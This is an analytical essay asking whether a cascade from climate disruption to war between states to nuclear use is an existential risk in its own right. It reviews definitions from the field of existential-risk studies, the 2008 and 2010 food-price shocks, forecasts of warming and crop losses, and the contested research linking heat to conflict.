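# Cascades from climate disruption to war to nuclear use: are they existential risks in their own right?

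## What existential-risk researchers mean by an existential risk

Existential-risk studies is a small academic field, roughly two decades old, whose members study events that could end human history or ruin it for good. They have mostly studied asteroid impacts, pandemics, nuclear war, advanced artificial intelligence and climate change separately. Some researchers now worry about a chain of events in which climate disruption makes war between states more likely, one of the wars goes nuclear, the damage leaves everyone less able to cope with the next shock, and humanity collapses and never recovers. Others accept that these links may exist but deny that the chain is an existential risk in its own right. Much of their disagreement is about the evidence on weather, war and famine, but some of it arises because "existential" has a technical meaning in this field and a looser one nearly everywhere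 else.

### Permanence

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the definition that most later ones copy or amend. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people could recover. A stolen car and a fatal crash each harm one person, but only the victim of the theft can recover. Among larger groups, people can recover from a national recession but not from a genocide. An existential risk threatens all of humanity with a harm from which nobody recovers. Bostrom called harms that people can recover from "endurable", and he applied the word even to a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years.

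Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, described ways humanity could lose its potential without dying out. One is unrecovered collapse, in which people survive but lose much of their economic and technological capacity and never regain it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, kept the idea but shortened the list. He defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's long-term potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but stays locked into a terrible form. When the Los Angeles Review of Books asked him for an example without extinction, Ord described a catastrophe that brings down civilisation and damages the environment so badly that the loss is permanent. People who study chains of climate disruption and war worry about a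 similar outcome.

A high death toll alone does not make an event an existential risk. In his later talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that Covid-19 had killed perhaps more than 25 million people but that the pandemic was not an existential risk.

Strictly, the catastrophe is the event, and the risk is the probability that it happens within a stated period, such as a century. That probability depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time. Not knowing how a chain of disasters would end therefore adds to the risk and does not justify setting it at zero.

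The field's emphasis on permanence owes much to a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984 and that Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. In his own view, the difference between the two wars was far greater.

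Parfit's answer depends on the future lives that extinction would prevent. Counting only deaths, it would look plainly wrong, because in a world of eight billion the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people and killing the survivors adds only 80 million. But the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years or so, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so 80 million survivors could have nearly all of human history ahead of them. Bostrom calculates that a billion people living at any one time for a billion years makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, or at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

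That sum rests on assumptions that many people reject. Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because some people would never be born. On her view, the last step in Parfit's comparison matters much less.

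Parfit's argument also assumes, without saying so, that the survivors of the 99% war eventually rebuild. If they never do, much of the future he wanted to protect is lost, and the war is much closer in badness to extinction than to peace. Most of the argument over climate, war and nuclear weapons is about whether survivors would rebuild, since very few researchers expect such a cascade to kill everyone directly.

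### Collapse and the death thresholds

Researchers usually call the risk of an enormous disaster, permanent or not, a global catastrophic risk, though the definition has changed over time. A 2008 book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, quoted in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, set no numerical threshold and referred loosely to risks that might cause "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". More recent definitions tend to use a death toll. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, use the death of 10% of the world's population as a rough benchmark. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, a research agenda on the worst outcomes of climate change, set the threshold at 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. They call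 the 10% version "global decimation risk".

With more than eight billion people alive, the 10% and 25% thresholds amount to over 800 million and over two billion deaths. By Ord's figure, Covid-19 killed about a third of one per cent of the world's population. Kemp and colleagues chose 10% to mark a loss with some precedent and 25% to mark one without, and they concede that the cut-offs are partly arbitrary and serve as rules of thumb. The exact figures matter less than the fact that neither threshold depends on whether the survivors recover, so a global catastrophe may or may not be existential.

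The meaning of "collapse" varies even more. Kemp and colleagues mean the fragmentation or failure of states, along with a fairly rapid, lasting and significant loss of capital and of a society's identity as a system. Arnscheidt and colleagues mean a rapid change after which the global system can no longer feed and supply most people. Another philosopher, William MacAskill, means the loss of the ability to make most industrial technology. A society could meet one of these definitions but not another, so a claim that climate change might "cause collapse" is vague unless its author defines the term.

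None of the three definitions requires the collapse to be permanent. Bostrom thought one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse caused by thermonuclear war, and he concluded that anyone who proposes a permanent collapse must explain why recovery would not occur. Several explanations exist, and all are contested.

Survivors of a collapse also could not know whether civilization would recover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, address this by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. Suppose a collapse leaves survivors with an even chance of ever recovering, and futures without recovery are worth very little. The collapse immediately destroys roughly half of the expected value, so it plausibly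 counts as existential even if the survivors' descendants later rebuild everything. Under a definition based on the actual outcome, that recovery would mean the collapse was not existential.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves compares these approaches with definitions based on extinction alone and on lost potential, and finds that making any of the broader ones precise takes some care. When a cascade's outcome is uncertain, the choice of definition determines whether "probably recoverable" is enough to rule it out as an existential risk.

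### Hazard and vulnerability

Two more terms, hazard and vulnerability, come from the study of ordinary disasters. A hazard is the event or process that does the initial damage, and vulnerability is whatever determines how much damage a given hazard does. If a teenager and an eighty-five-year-old slip on the same icy step, the teenager might get a bruise while the eighty-five-year-old breaks a hip. The fall is the hazard, and brittle bone is the vulnerability. Salting the step would have prevented both injuries. Stronger bones would have prevented the broken hip and also helped in every later fall.

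Societies show the same pattern. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, gives the example of Caracol, a Mayan city-state that went through two droughts of about equal severity. It came through one with few signs of breakdown, while the other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The largest difference seems to have been that war and inequality had already divided the city when the damaging drought arrived. Patchy evidence from a single city proves little about the modern world, but the case shows why a drought's severity is not enough to predict the harm that follows.

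Kemp concludes from such cases that "no single hazard is an existential risk". This is too strong as a general rule, because a large enough asteroid could plausibly kill everyone however well people had organised themselves, but it is a fair description of climate change and most wars. The number of people a failed harvest kills depends on grain stocks, trade, and whether neighbouring governments are at war. On this view, researchers should estimate the overall probability of catastrophe in a given period and treat climate change and nuclear weapons as contributors to it. A researcher who assesses each hazard separately will tend to find that climate change could not end humanity, and may miss what it could do in combination with other hazards.

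### The dispute over the word

The sharpest criticism of this vocabulary is that judging whether humanity has lost its potential requires first deciding what humanity ought to become. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) direct this criticism at Bostrom in particular, who ties potential to "technological maturity", meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. By that standard, they point out, a humanity that lived sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technical progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. They doubt that many people would agree.

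Ord leaves open what humanity's "potential" is. He proposes that humanity first bring the risks down to a safe level and then hold a long collective discussion about it. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can protect humanity's potential before knowing what it is, and that choices made along the way will favour some futures over others. They also find the definitions too vague for a repeatable assessment, because it is unclear how severe the loss must be and how sure anyone must be that it is permanent. By their account, the vagueness also misleads outsiders, with the media repeatedly reporting Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe as an estimate of extinction.

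They propose studying the probability of extinction and of global catastrophe as empirical questions, and treating the ethics of extinction and of rival forms of society as a separate inquiry. Similarly, Kemp and colleagues call the usual definition "deeply ambiguous" and work with extinction and mass death instead. Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term "existential risk", arguing that using it means judging how bad various outcomes are compared with extinction. They write about global catastrophic risk, extinction risk and collapse risk.

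How much the definition of an existential risk matters depends on where a chain of disasters ends. Almost everyone agrees that extinction is an outcome to avoid, but people disagree about how bad some outcomes are in which humans survive. If a few hundred million farmers lived on without industry for the rest of human history, someone who prizes technological progress would rank that outcome close to extinction. Someone who cares most about freedom or equality might not, though both would count the billions of deaths along the way as an immense disaster.

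Dropping the word "existential", however, can blur the difference between temporary and permanent losses. Two wars could each kill 30% of humanity, with one followed by two centuries of rebuilding and the other ending industrial life for good. Their death tolls would be the same, and the term "collapse risk" would not distinguish them unless someone added that the collapse was permanent. The phrase "unrecoverable collapse" makes the difference plainer, and people can ask how likely such a collapse is while they still disagree about how it compares with extinction.

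Politicians and officials usually use "existential threat" to mean a very grave danger, or a danger to the existence of a particular country or community. António Guterres used the phrase for climate change as UN Secretary-General, and a government whose islands lie barely above sea level can use it without exaggeration. Kemp notes that peer-reviewed papers have also called global warming an existential threat without defining the term, so readers cannot tell whether it means that warming could lead to human extinction. Someone's use of the phrase is therefore poor evidence that they consider climate change an existential risk in the technical sense.

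Taken separately, most links in a chain from climate disruption to nuclear use are not existential risks in that sense. Bostrom classed moderate global warming and conventional world war as endurable, and he did not consider a limited nuclear war, such as one between India and Pakistan, existential either. The exception was an all-out nuclear war of the kind the United States and the Soviet Union could have fought, whose effects he thought might last long enough to qualify. But he considered each event on its own, and a drought, a conventional war and a limited nuclear exchange may occur together. His classification leaves open what would make a chain of such disasters an existential risk when none of them is one alone.

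## What a risk cascade is, and the argument that one could be existential

Kemp and colleagues define a risk cascade as a chain that starts when one adverse impact triggers a set of linked risks. For example, a drought ruins a harvest, food prices rise, crowds riot and a government falls, with each harm helping to cause the next. Cascades can be any size under this definition, from a burst water main that closes a hospital to a drought that ends in nuclear war. Most are small and stop early, so calling something a risk cascade is not evidence that it is very dangerous.

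### Compound risk, systemic risk, synchronous failure and polycrisis

Writers on global catastrophe often move between "risk cascade" and four overlapping terms. One of these is compound risk, the risk of disasters in which several hazards strike at the same time. In an example from Kemp and colleagues, a cyclone wrecks the electricity grid and leaves people exposed to a deadly heat wave that follows. This is a compound disaster because the cyclone does not cause the heat wave. If a hospital closes because the cyclone cuts its power, the closure is part of a cascade.

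In a risk cascade, one hazard helps cause the next. If a drought helps start a war and the war goes nuclear, that is a cascade. If a nuclear war begins for unrelated reasons and its survivors then have to farm in a climate damaged by warming, the two hazards have coincided. People who worry about climate change and nuclear war together may have either case in mind, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

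Systemic risk is the potential for individual failures to bring down a whole system, such as banking or the grain trade. This usually happens through a cascade, though many cascades stop before the system fails. A system can also fail without a cascade, for instance if dust from an asteroid impact ruined harvests on every continent at once.

*Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes a more specific pattern, in which crises build up separately in different systems, break out at about the same time and make each other worse. It names three processes that produce this pattern, one of which is a cascade. In a "long fuse big bang", stress builds slowly until it exceeds a society's capacity to cope, and then conditions change abruptly. "Simultaneous stresses" combine within one system, sometimes multiplying each other's effects. In a "ramifying cascade", the effects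 of a sudden shock to one part of a tightly connected network spread to distant parts.

One of the two examples Homer-Dixon and colleagues give is the crash of 2008. Oil climbed from $90 to nearly $150 a barrel between January and June 2008, while American banks were already struggling with bad mortgage debt. When US petrol passed $4 a gallon in early June, many families with long commutes could no longer afford houses in the outer suburbs. Defaults soared, and securities backed by those mortgages lost much of their value. The weight Homer-Dixon and colleagues give to oil is open to question, since they concede that researchers disagree about what set off the global crisis.

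The broadest term is polycrisis, and its meaning has changed. *A Call for An International Research Program* (Homer-Dixon, Renn and colleagues, 2021) warned of a global polycrisis, meaning a single crisis of runaway failures that "irreversibly degrades humanity's prospects", which is close to Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. The 2024 definition that Arnscheidt and colleagues use requires only that entangled global crises "significantly degrade" those prospects. Under the newer definition, the world could be in a polycrisis today without facing an existential risk from it.

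### Two food-price shocks

The average world price of food nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008. Homer-Dixon and colleagues attribute this to a combination of causes. Demand was growing steadily, expensive oil had raised the cost of farming, and rich countries were encouraging farmers to grow crops for fuel. Many governments had run down their grain reserves because they trusted the world market to supply them. Stocks left over from 2007 were low, so an extended drought in Australia and other shocks moved prices far more than they would have in a better-supplied year.

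Brazil, India, Vietnam and other countries then banned some food exports, which protected their own consumers but raised prices for everyone else. Tens of millions of people suffered, malnutrition in poor countries rose for a time, and riots broke out in dozens of countries, including Bangladesh, Cameroon, Egypt and Yemen.

The crisis partly fits the definition of a risk cascade. Scarcity led to export bans, which raised prices, which led to riots. But the drought did not cause the biofuel policies or the price of oil, so the crisis was in large part a compound disaster that included a cascade. To blame the drought, a historian would have to show how much prices would have risen without it.

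The chain also ended. Higher prices gave farmers a reason to plant more, and the following year food production in the major wheat and maize exporting countries rose by 25% to 30%. Researchers call this a dampening feedback, because the price rise set off a reaction that reduced it. Prices did not return to the levels of the 1990s, though, and Homer-Dixon and colleagues think they became more volatile.

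A second shock followed in August 2010, when drought and record heat damaged Russia's crops and the government banned grain exports. By spring 2011, world food prices averaged 20% above their 2008 levels. Homer-Dixon and colleagues consider high food prices a likely trigger of the uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010 and spread to nearly ten countries in the Middle East and North Africa. But most countries faced the same price rise without an uprising, so local grievances must have mattered a great deal.

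On the most generous reading, a heat wave in Russia contributed to civil wars in Libya and Syria, and nuclear-armed states intervened in both, but no one used a nuclear weapon. The two shocks are good evidence that bad weather can spread harm across borders through trade and politics. They are much weaker evidence on whether such harm could become a global catastrophe, because in both cases most of the world's farms, ports and governments kept working.

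### Why a large shock might behave differently

Researchers who expect larger shocks to end worse often picture the world as a ball resting in a valley. The ball's position stands for the combined state of the world's economy, politics and food supply. A small shock pushes the ball up the slope and it rolls back, as when food production recovered after 2008. A large enough shock pushes it over the hilltop, and it rolls into another valley without any further push.

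Arnscheidt and colleagues use this picture to separate several meanings of vulnerability. The first valley may be shallow, so a modest shock can dislodge the ball. The slope on the far side may be steep, which represents amplifying feedbacks, in which each harm causes more harm. The second valley may be a terrible place to end up, and they would count a collapse of the global system as one such valley. If that valley is also deep, the ball stays there, which represents an unrecoverable collapse.

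The picture reduces thousands of variables to one left-to-right position, and Arnscheidt and colleagues call it "vastly oversimplified". They add that one hazard can amplify another without the system passing any tipping point. More importantly, drawing a second valley does not show that one exists, or how large a shock would be needed to reach it. Homer-Dixon and colleagues count the Great Depression and the Second World War among the few truly global crises of the past. Within a few decades of both, the world had more people and more industry than ever. This is some evidence that the present valley is deep, although neither crisis included a large nuclear war.

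Connections between countries affect how the global system responds to shocks. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment from Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, in which someone leans a hundred ladders against a wall and ties them together. Each ladder is then much less likely to fall, because the others hold it up, but if one falls, they all do.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose ten countries can each survive the loss of 10 units of food, and a drought destroys 50 units in one of them. Without trade, that country starves. If all ten share the loss equally through trade, each loses 5 units and all survive. Now suppose droughts hit three countries at once, destroying 150 units in total. Without trade, three countries starve and seven are unaffected. With equal sharing, each country loses 15 units, more than it can survive, and all ten starve.

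In a severe food shock, governments would ban exports, as several did in 2008, rather than share food equally to the point of ruin. Hunger would therefore probably be worst in countries that import most of their grain. Connections between countries also help with recovery, because undamaged regions can send food, money and expertise to damaged ones.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues think outside help is becoming less dependable. When the Soviet Union collapsed, most of the world was unaffected and could trade with its successor states, lend to them and advise them. In a tightly connected world economy, a crisis is more likely to also hit the countries that could have helped. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that uniformity adds to the problem, because a few staple grains, grown in a few countries and sold by a few companies, now feed much of humanity.

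How likely such large shocks are depends partly on warming. Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate for the four largest maize-producing regions, which grow 87% of the world's maize. It puts the yearly chance of production losses above 10% at 7% with 2 °C of warming and 86% with 4 °C. The 86% figure, however, assumes slightly more warming than the 2.1 to 3.9 °C by 2100 that they gave in 2022 for the world's current path.

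### How cascades entered the study of existential risk

In 2018 two groups proposed alternatives to listing hazards one by one, and Arnscheidt and colleagues build on both. Avin and colleagues classified catastrophes by which critical system is threatened, how the damage spreads, and how prevention fails. Liu, Lauta and Maas distinguished hazards from vulnerability and exposure, meaning the points at which a hazard can reach people. Both schemes allowed for disasters that no single dramatic event would explain.

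Beard, Kemp and five colleagues applied these ideas to climate change in 2021 and suggested that environmental and social damage could reinforce each other in "global systems death spirals". Beard and Kemp (2024) later argued in *Existential Change* that others in the field had assessed climate change by replacing a hard question with an easier one. Ord asked whether the direct effects of warming could make the Earth uninhabitable, and MacAskill asked whether they could make farming impossible. Neither question covers harm that comes through war, trade or politics.

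Beard and Kemp also think that researchers focus too much on the global average temperature. They argue that 3 °C of warming might be manageable in a cooperative and fairly equal world with good technology, but could be catastrophic in a world of hostile and divided states. This is plausible, but it makes their approach hard to use. Anyone estimating the danger for 2100 would need to forecast that year's international politics, which nobody can do with much confidence.

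In 2022 Kemp and colleagues brought the idea to a much wider scientific audience. They gave four reasons to think that climate change could lead to a global catastrophe:

- Changes in climate played a part in the fall or transformation of many earlier societies, and in all five of the great mass extinctions of the past 540 million years or so.
- Climate change could directly trigger other catastrophic risks, including international conflict.
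- It could weaken many countries at once through lost income, land, water and food, until several systems fail together.
- It could damage humanity's ability to recover from some other disaster, such as a nuclear war.

Kemp and colleagues also mapped where extreme heat might coincide with weak government. Today about 30 million people live in places with average annual temperatures above 29 °C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. In a scenario with medium-high emissions and population growth, about two billion would by 2070. Many of these areas are in states already ranked as fragile, and the same map marks the capitals of nuclear-armed states. They describe the comparison as a rough proxy, since the index of fragile states measures only present conditions. The overlap also doesn't show whether heat would make any of these governments more likely to fight.

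Kemp and colleagues wanted other scientists to map the links between climate, hunger and conflict, and to run standard disaster scenarios through computer models like those built to study the 2007–08 financial crisis. They thought a global failure would probably start in one region and spread. They said little evidence exists partly because researchers have neglected the subject. A review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 189, or 9%, had a dedicated discussion of extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict. This neglect means the danger could be larger than most scientists assume, but it is not evidence that the danger is larger.

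The link to nuclear weapons has had even less attention. Homer-Dixon and colleagues listed energy, food, water, climate and finance as the five systems they most wanted to see studied together, but not armies or arsenals. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that research on cascades and polycrises includes little on any hazard other than climate change. Homer-Dixon and colleagues also sketched a chain in which an abrupt climate shift cuts world food output and leads to state failure and broad international conflict. They called it "grossly simplistic", because a real crisis would have many causes and would probably grow out of smaller crises.

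### The cascade argument

The cascade argument combines claims that these researchers mostly make separately. Its conclusion is that a chain running from climate disruption through war to nuclear use is an existential risk in its own right. It has five premises:

1. Climate disruption makes war between states more likely, or makes such wars worse.
2. War between states can lead to the use of nuclear weapons.
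3. Large-scale nuclear use would starve much of the world.
4. The resulting collapse could be permanent, partly because the climate would still be damaged.
5. Separate estimates of the risk from climate change and from nuclear war do not already count this danger.

The wars that matter most to this argument are those that involve nuclear-armed states or their close allies. Evidence that drought causes more riots and civil wars, which are much more common than wars between states, would not be enough to support it. Kemp and colleagues themselves call the relationship between climate and conflict "complicated".

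Hardly anyone disputes that war can lead to nuclear use, since the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945. People disagree about how often it would, given that nuclear-armed states have since fought several wars without using the weapons. Whether the premise about starvation holds depends on how many weapons are used and how much soot the burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight. The premise would not hold for a war that destroyed only a few military bases.

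Permanence is the hardest premise to test, because nobody has seen a global industrial society collapse. If climate damage would hinder recovery, it is an example of what Kemp and colleagues call latent risk, which is dormant in normal times and becomes active after a disaster. They point out that large farming societies appeared only after the climate became stable about 12,000 years ago. Survivors of a nuclear war would have to rebuild without that stability, since much of the carbon dioxide already in the air would outlast the soot by centuries.

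Written as a calculation, the argument has climate change entering the chain in two places. Let *W* be the chance of a war between nuclear-armed states this century, *n* the chance that such a war leads to large-scale nuclear use, *f* the chance that this causes a worldwide famine and collapse, and *c* the chance that the collapse is permanent. The existential risk from the chain is then

*R* = *W* × *n* × *f* × *c*.

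Suppose, for illustration, that without climate change *W* is 10%, *n* is 10%, *f* is 50% and *c* is 10%. Then *R* is 5 in 10,000. If climate change raises the chance of war to 12% and the chance that collapse is permanent to 15%, *R* rises to 9 in 10,000. Of the extra 4 in 10,000, the higher chance of war alone adds 1, the higher chance of permanent collapse alone adds 2.5, and the remaining 0.5 comes from the two combined.

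The numbers are invented, but the structure is useful. If climate change had no effect on war, the first premise would be false and the cascade would no longer start with the climate. Climate change would still add 2.5 in 10,000 to the risk by making recovery harder, through the coincidence of hazards described earlier. The calculation is too simple in places. Climate stress might also raise *n* by making governments quicker to escalate, and it might make wars larger without making them more frequent.

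Sceptics can also use the fact that *R* is a product, so one very small factor makes the whole risk very small, however large the others are. According to the premises, nuclear use "can" follow and collapse "could" be permanent, which is enough to show that the risk is above zero. Someone can accept both premises and still think the total is tiny. To show that the risk is worth worrying about, a defender of the argument needs to estimate how large each factor is.

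The first four premises are empirical claims that historians, climate scientists and agronomists can investigate, though the evidence gets thinner further along the chain. How permanent a loss must be to count as existential also depends partly on definitions that philosophers dispute. The fifth premise concerns what forecasters had in mind when they produced their estimates.

In the invented example, a forecaster who considered every cause of nuclear war, including climate stress, and every obstacle to recovery should already have given 9 in 10,000 as the existential risk from nuclear war. Adding another 4 for the cascade would count the same disasters twice. A forecaster who imagined a nuclear war in today's climate might have given 5. If a colleague then estimated the risk from climate change by asking only whether heat could kill everyone, that estimate would also leave out the missing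 4, and the premise would be true of the pair. The chance of the disaster is the same in both cases, but only in the second should someone who has the two separate estimates add 4 to them.

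## Whether a changing climate makes war more likely

Most researchers who take seriously the idea that climate change makes war more likely think it would do so through food. In this account, warming ruins harvests, people who have lost their livelihoods take up arms against their own government, and the fighting draws in neighbouring countries. How far this could go depends first on how much warming is coming.

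### How much warming to expect

According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), the global average temperature in 2024 was 1.55 °C above the 1850–1900 average, the usual stand-in for the preindustrial climate. Temperatures vary from year to year, so one year above 1.5 °C does not mean the long-term average has passed that mark. Still, every year from 2015 to 2024 ranks among the warmest on record.

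In 2022, Kemp and colleagues estimated that the path the world was on could lead to as much as 3.9 °C of warming by 2100. They expected about 2.4 °C if governments kept all the promises they had made for 2030, and about 2.1 °C if they also met their long-term targets. In *Climate Change & Longtermism*, a report from the same year, John Halstead thought 2.7 °C was the most likely result of existing policies. He gave 4 °C a chance of about 5% and 6 °C a chance well below 1%. In earlier forecasts, 4 °C had been the most likely outcome and 6 °C had been more than 10% likely. Halstead helped set up a fund for climate charities and wants governments to spend more on the problem. He is also one of the most thorough critics of the idea that climate change could cause a war between great powers.

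Warming forecasts fell partly because emissions did not grow as fast as people had feared. Many of the most severe predictions assume the highest of four standard emissions pathways, and Ord wrote in 2024 that the world was heading somewhere between the two lowest. Scientists also learned more about climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The doubling alone would add about 1.2 °C, but feedbacks such as extra water vapour and shifting cloud add more warming, and how much is hard to estimate. For forty years the likely range for climate sensitivity stayed at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, has now narrowed it to 2.5 to 4 °C and considers it 95% likely that the figure is below 5 °C.

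The narrower range excludes some of the mildest outcomes along with the most extreme ones. Warming of 2 to 3 °C is now the central expectation, so the first premise depends mostly on how that much warming would affect politics.

Kemp and colleagues are less reassured. They give an 18% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C. This fits badly with the IPCC's 95% chance that it is below 5 °C, since together the two figures would put a 13% chance on the half-degree between 4.5 and 5 °C. Kemp and colleagues make a better point when they note that many models leave out feedbacks such as thawing permafrost and burning rainforest. In some simulations, banks of low cloud break up once carbon dioxide gets high enough, adding about 8 °C of warming. Halstead puts the threshold at about 1,200 parts per million, compared with 415 when he was writing, and finds it hard to think of a plausible path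 that reaches it.

### What warming does to harvests

Without adaptation, and ignoring the fertilising effect of extra carbon dioxide, each degree of warming would cut average world yields of maize by about 7%, wheat by 6%, and rice and soybeans by 3%. Halstead takes these figures from a 2017 study by Chuang Zhao and colleagues. Farmers and governments have decades to react to a slow decline of that size, but only months to react to sudden losses in several exporting countries at once, like those behind the food-price shocks of 2008 and 2010.

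The best-known estimate of such losses is the one for maize already mentioned, a yearly chance of 7% at 2 °C and 86% at 4 °C. Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues, who produced it in 2018, put today's chance close to zero. They measured losses against today's average harvest and assumed that plant breeders would make no progress on heat tolerance. At 4 °C the normal harvest would then be well below today's, so almost every year would count as a loss. Harvests would also vary more from year to year, but the 86% mostly reflects a lasting decline without adaptation.

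In 2019, Franziska Gaupp and colleagues estimated how often all five of the world's main breadbaskets would have bad growing weather in the same year. They defined bad weather as at least as harsh as the weather associated with the poorest quarter of past harvests. For maize, such years came about once in 16 years in the past and would come more than once every two years at 2 °C of warming. For wheat, the interval would shrink from 43 years to about 15. The losses in such a year would be modest, about 2% of world maize production and 1% of wheat. The 1988 drought in the United States alone destroyed nearly three times as much maize.

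Historical records show the same trend. *Increased probability of hot and dry weather extremes during the growing season* covers 1980 to 2009 and finds that spells of combined heat and drought cut yields of all four main crops everywhere. These spells became more common over the period, up to six times more common for wheat. The change looks much smaller in *Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production*, which estimates that the yearly chance of trouble in all maize breadbaskets at once rose from 0.8% to 1.1% between the early and late parts of 1961 to 2016. Both figures are far below Gaupp's one year in 16, presumably because of a stricter definition of trouble. A probability of "breadbasket failure" is hard to interpret without knowing how bad the weather has to be and how many regions it has to hit.

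The newest study, *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events* (Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua, 2026), used climate models to simulate soil moisture across the world's maize fields and look for years in which drought would cover a share of the maize area far beyond any previous record. With medium emissions, the chance of at least one such year between 2026 and 2099 is 52%, though individual models range from 32% to 80%. That is at least seven times the chance in a world without long-term soil drying, and most of the difference comes from Brazil, Europe and the United States. Several fairly bad regional droughts in the same year are enough to cause such a year, even if no region has a record drought. The study measured the area in drought rather than the harvest lost, and a field in drought can still produce some maize.

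Halstead accepts that simultaneous crop losses will become more common but thinks rising farm productivity will outweigh them. Crop yields have at least tripled in the past sixty years, and he thinks it reasonable to expect them to double over the next eighty. If a harvest grows from 100 to 200, a bad year that destroys a fifth of it still leaves 160. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization also projects that technical progress will outpace climate damage until 2050 in almost every scenario and region. Halstead expects food consumption per person to be higher than today's even with 4 °C of warming, but he says the poorest farmers in the tropics would suffer badly.

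Rising productivity makes it less likely that warming will cause long-term hunger, but it does little to rule out another food price shock like that of 2008, or a worse one. By the time the harvest reaches 200, more people and livestock will depend on it, so a sudden drop to 160 would be a crisis even though 160 is more than the world grows today. The 2008 shock itself came after decades of rising yields.

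Yields may also grow more slowly than Halstead expects. In a 2013 study that he cites, Deepak Ray and colleagues calculated that current rates of improvement would raise world production of each main crop by only 38% to 67% by 2050, while demand was on course to double.

### Heat, riots and civil war

Researchers know most about violence between individuals. In experiments, people in uncomfortably hot rooms behave more aggressively, and in one police training exercise, officers in a hot room were more likely to draw and fire their weapons. Violent crime also rises in summer in many countries. The link between heat and this kind of violence is fairly uncontroversial, but it has little to do with the cascade argument because such violence does not start wars between states.

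For larger groups, the evidence is contentious. In 2013, the economists Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel combined the results of earlier studies and reported that research on climate and conflict agreed much more than people had recognised. In their 2015 update, a temperature rise of one standard deviation, roughly the ordinary variation from one year to the next in a given place, was associated with 11.3% more conflict between groups and 2.4% more violence between individuals. By 2050, warming of about 2.5 °C would raise temperatures in every region by two to four standard deviations.

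They included only studies that compare a place with itself, such as Kenya in a hot year with Kenya in a cooler one. Kenya's history, borders and ethnic make-up are then the same on both sides of the comparison. Comparing Kenya with Norway would mix up the effect of the weather with the effects of everything else that differs between them. They also excluded studies that adjust for income, because heat can cause civil war by making people poorer, and holding income constant removes that effect.

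Halvard Buhaug and other researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo disagreed, at first over an earlier paper. In 2009 Burke and colleagues had found that in Africa each extra degree raised the chance of civil war by 4.5 percentage points. They predicted that civil wars there would be about 50% more common by 2030, even if African economies and democracies did well. Buhaug replied that the number of major civil wars in Africa fell by about half between 2002 and 2008, as the continent kept warming. When Burke's team added those years to their data, the link between heat and war disappeared. The team attributed this to unusually fast economic growth and more democracy. Halstead is unpersuaded, because they had predicted that warming would outweigh both.

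The result also depended on what counted as a war. Burke's team counted only years with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so a civil war in Sierra Leone that lasted from 1991 to 2000 entered the data only for 1998 and 1999. With a threshold of 500 or 2,000 deaths, the effect of temperature falls to about zero. Hsiang and a co-author answered that Buhaug's estimates were too imprecise to contradict the original one. They were right, but the original finding still has little support outside one definition of war and one period.

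Halstead agrees with the economists on method but doubts their 11.3% estimate. Their measure of group conflict includes riots, coups and changes of government, and it draws on two papers that found bad weather made countries more democratic. Of the ten studies they used on temperature and civil conflict, seven cover Africa, two the whole world and one Indonesia, though Asia had nearly half of the world's active civil wars in 2014. One of the two global studies found slightly fewer outbreaks in hotter years overall and slightly more in poor countries, but neither result was distinguishable from chance.

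Publication bias is another problem, because journals prefer striking results. If researchers published everything, studies with more data would tend to give clearer results, but in this collection that tendency is weak. Burke and his co-authors thought it was strong enough to rule out serious distortion. Halstead disagrees and guesses that the true effect is below 5% per standard deviation. His figure is a rough correction based on the typical size of such exaggerations in psychology and medicine.

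Halstead puts battle deaths in Africa since 2000 at about 5,000 a year, and estimates that the economists' figure would raise this to 40,000 in a world 5 °C warmer. That estimate is too high, because eight steps of 11% come to roughly a doubling, or between 9,000 and 12,000 deaths a year. War kills many more people through hunger and disease than in battle, but the total would still be far below any threshold for a global catastrophe.

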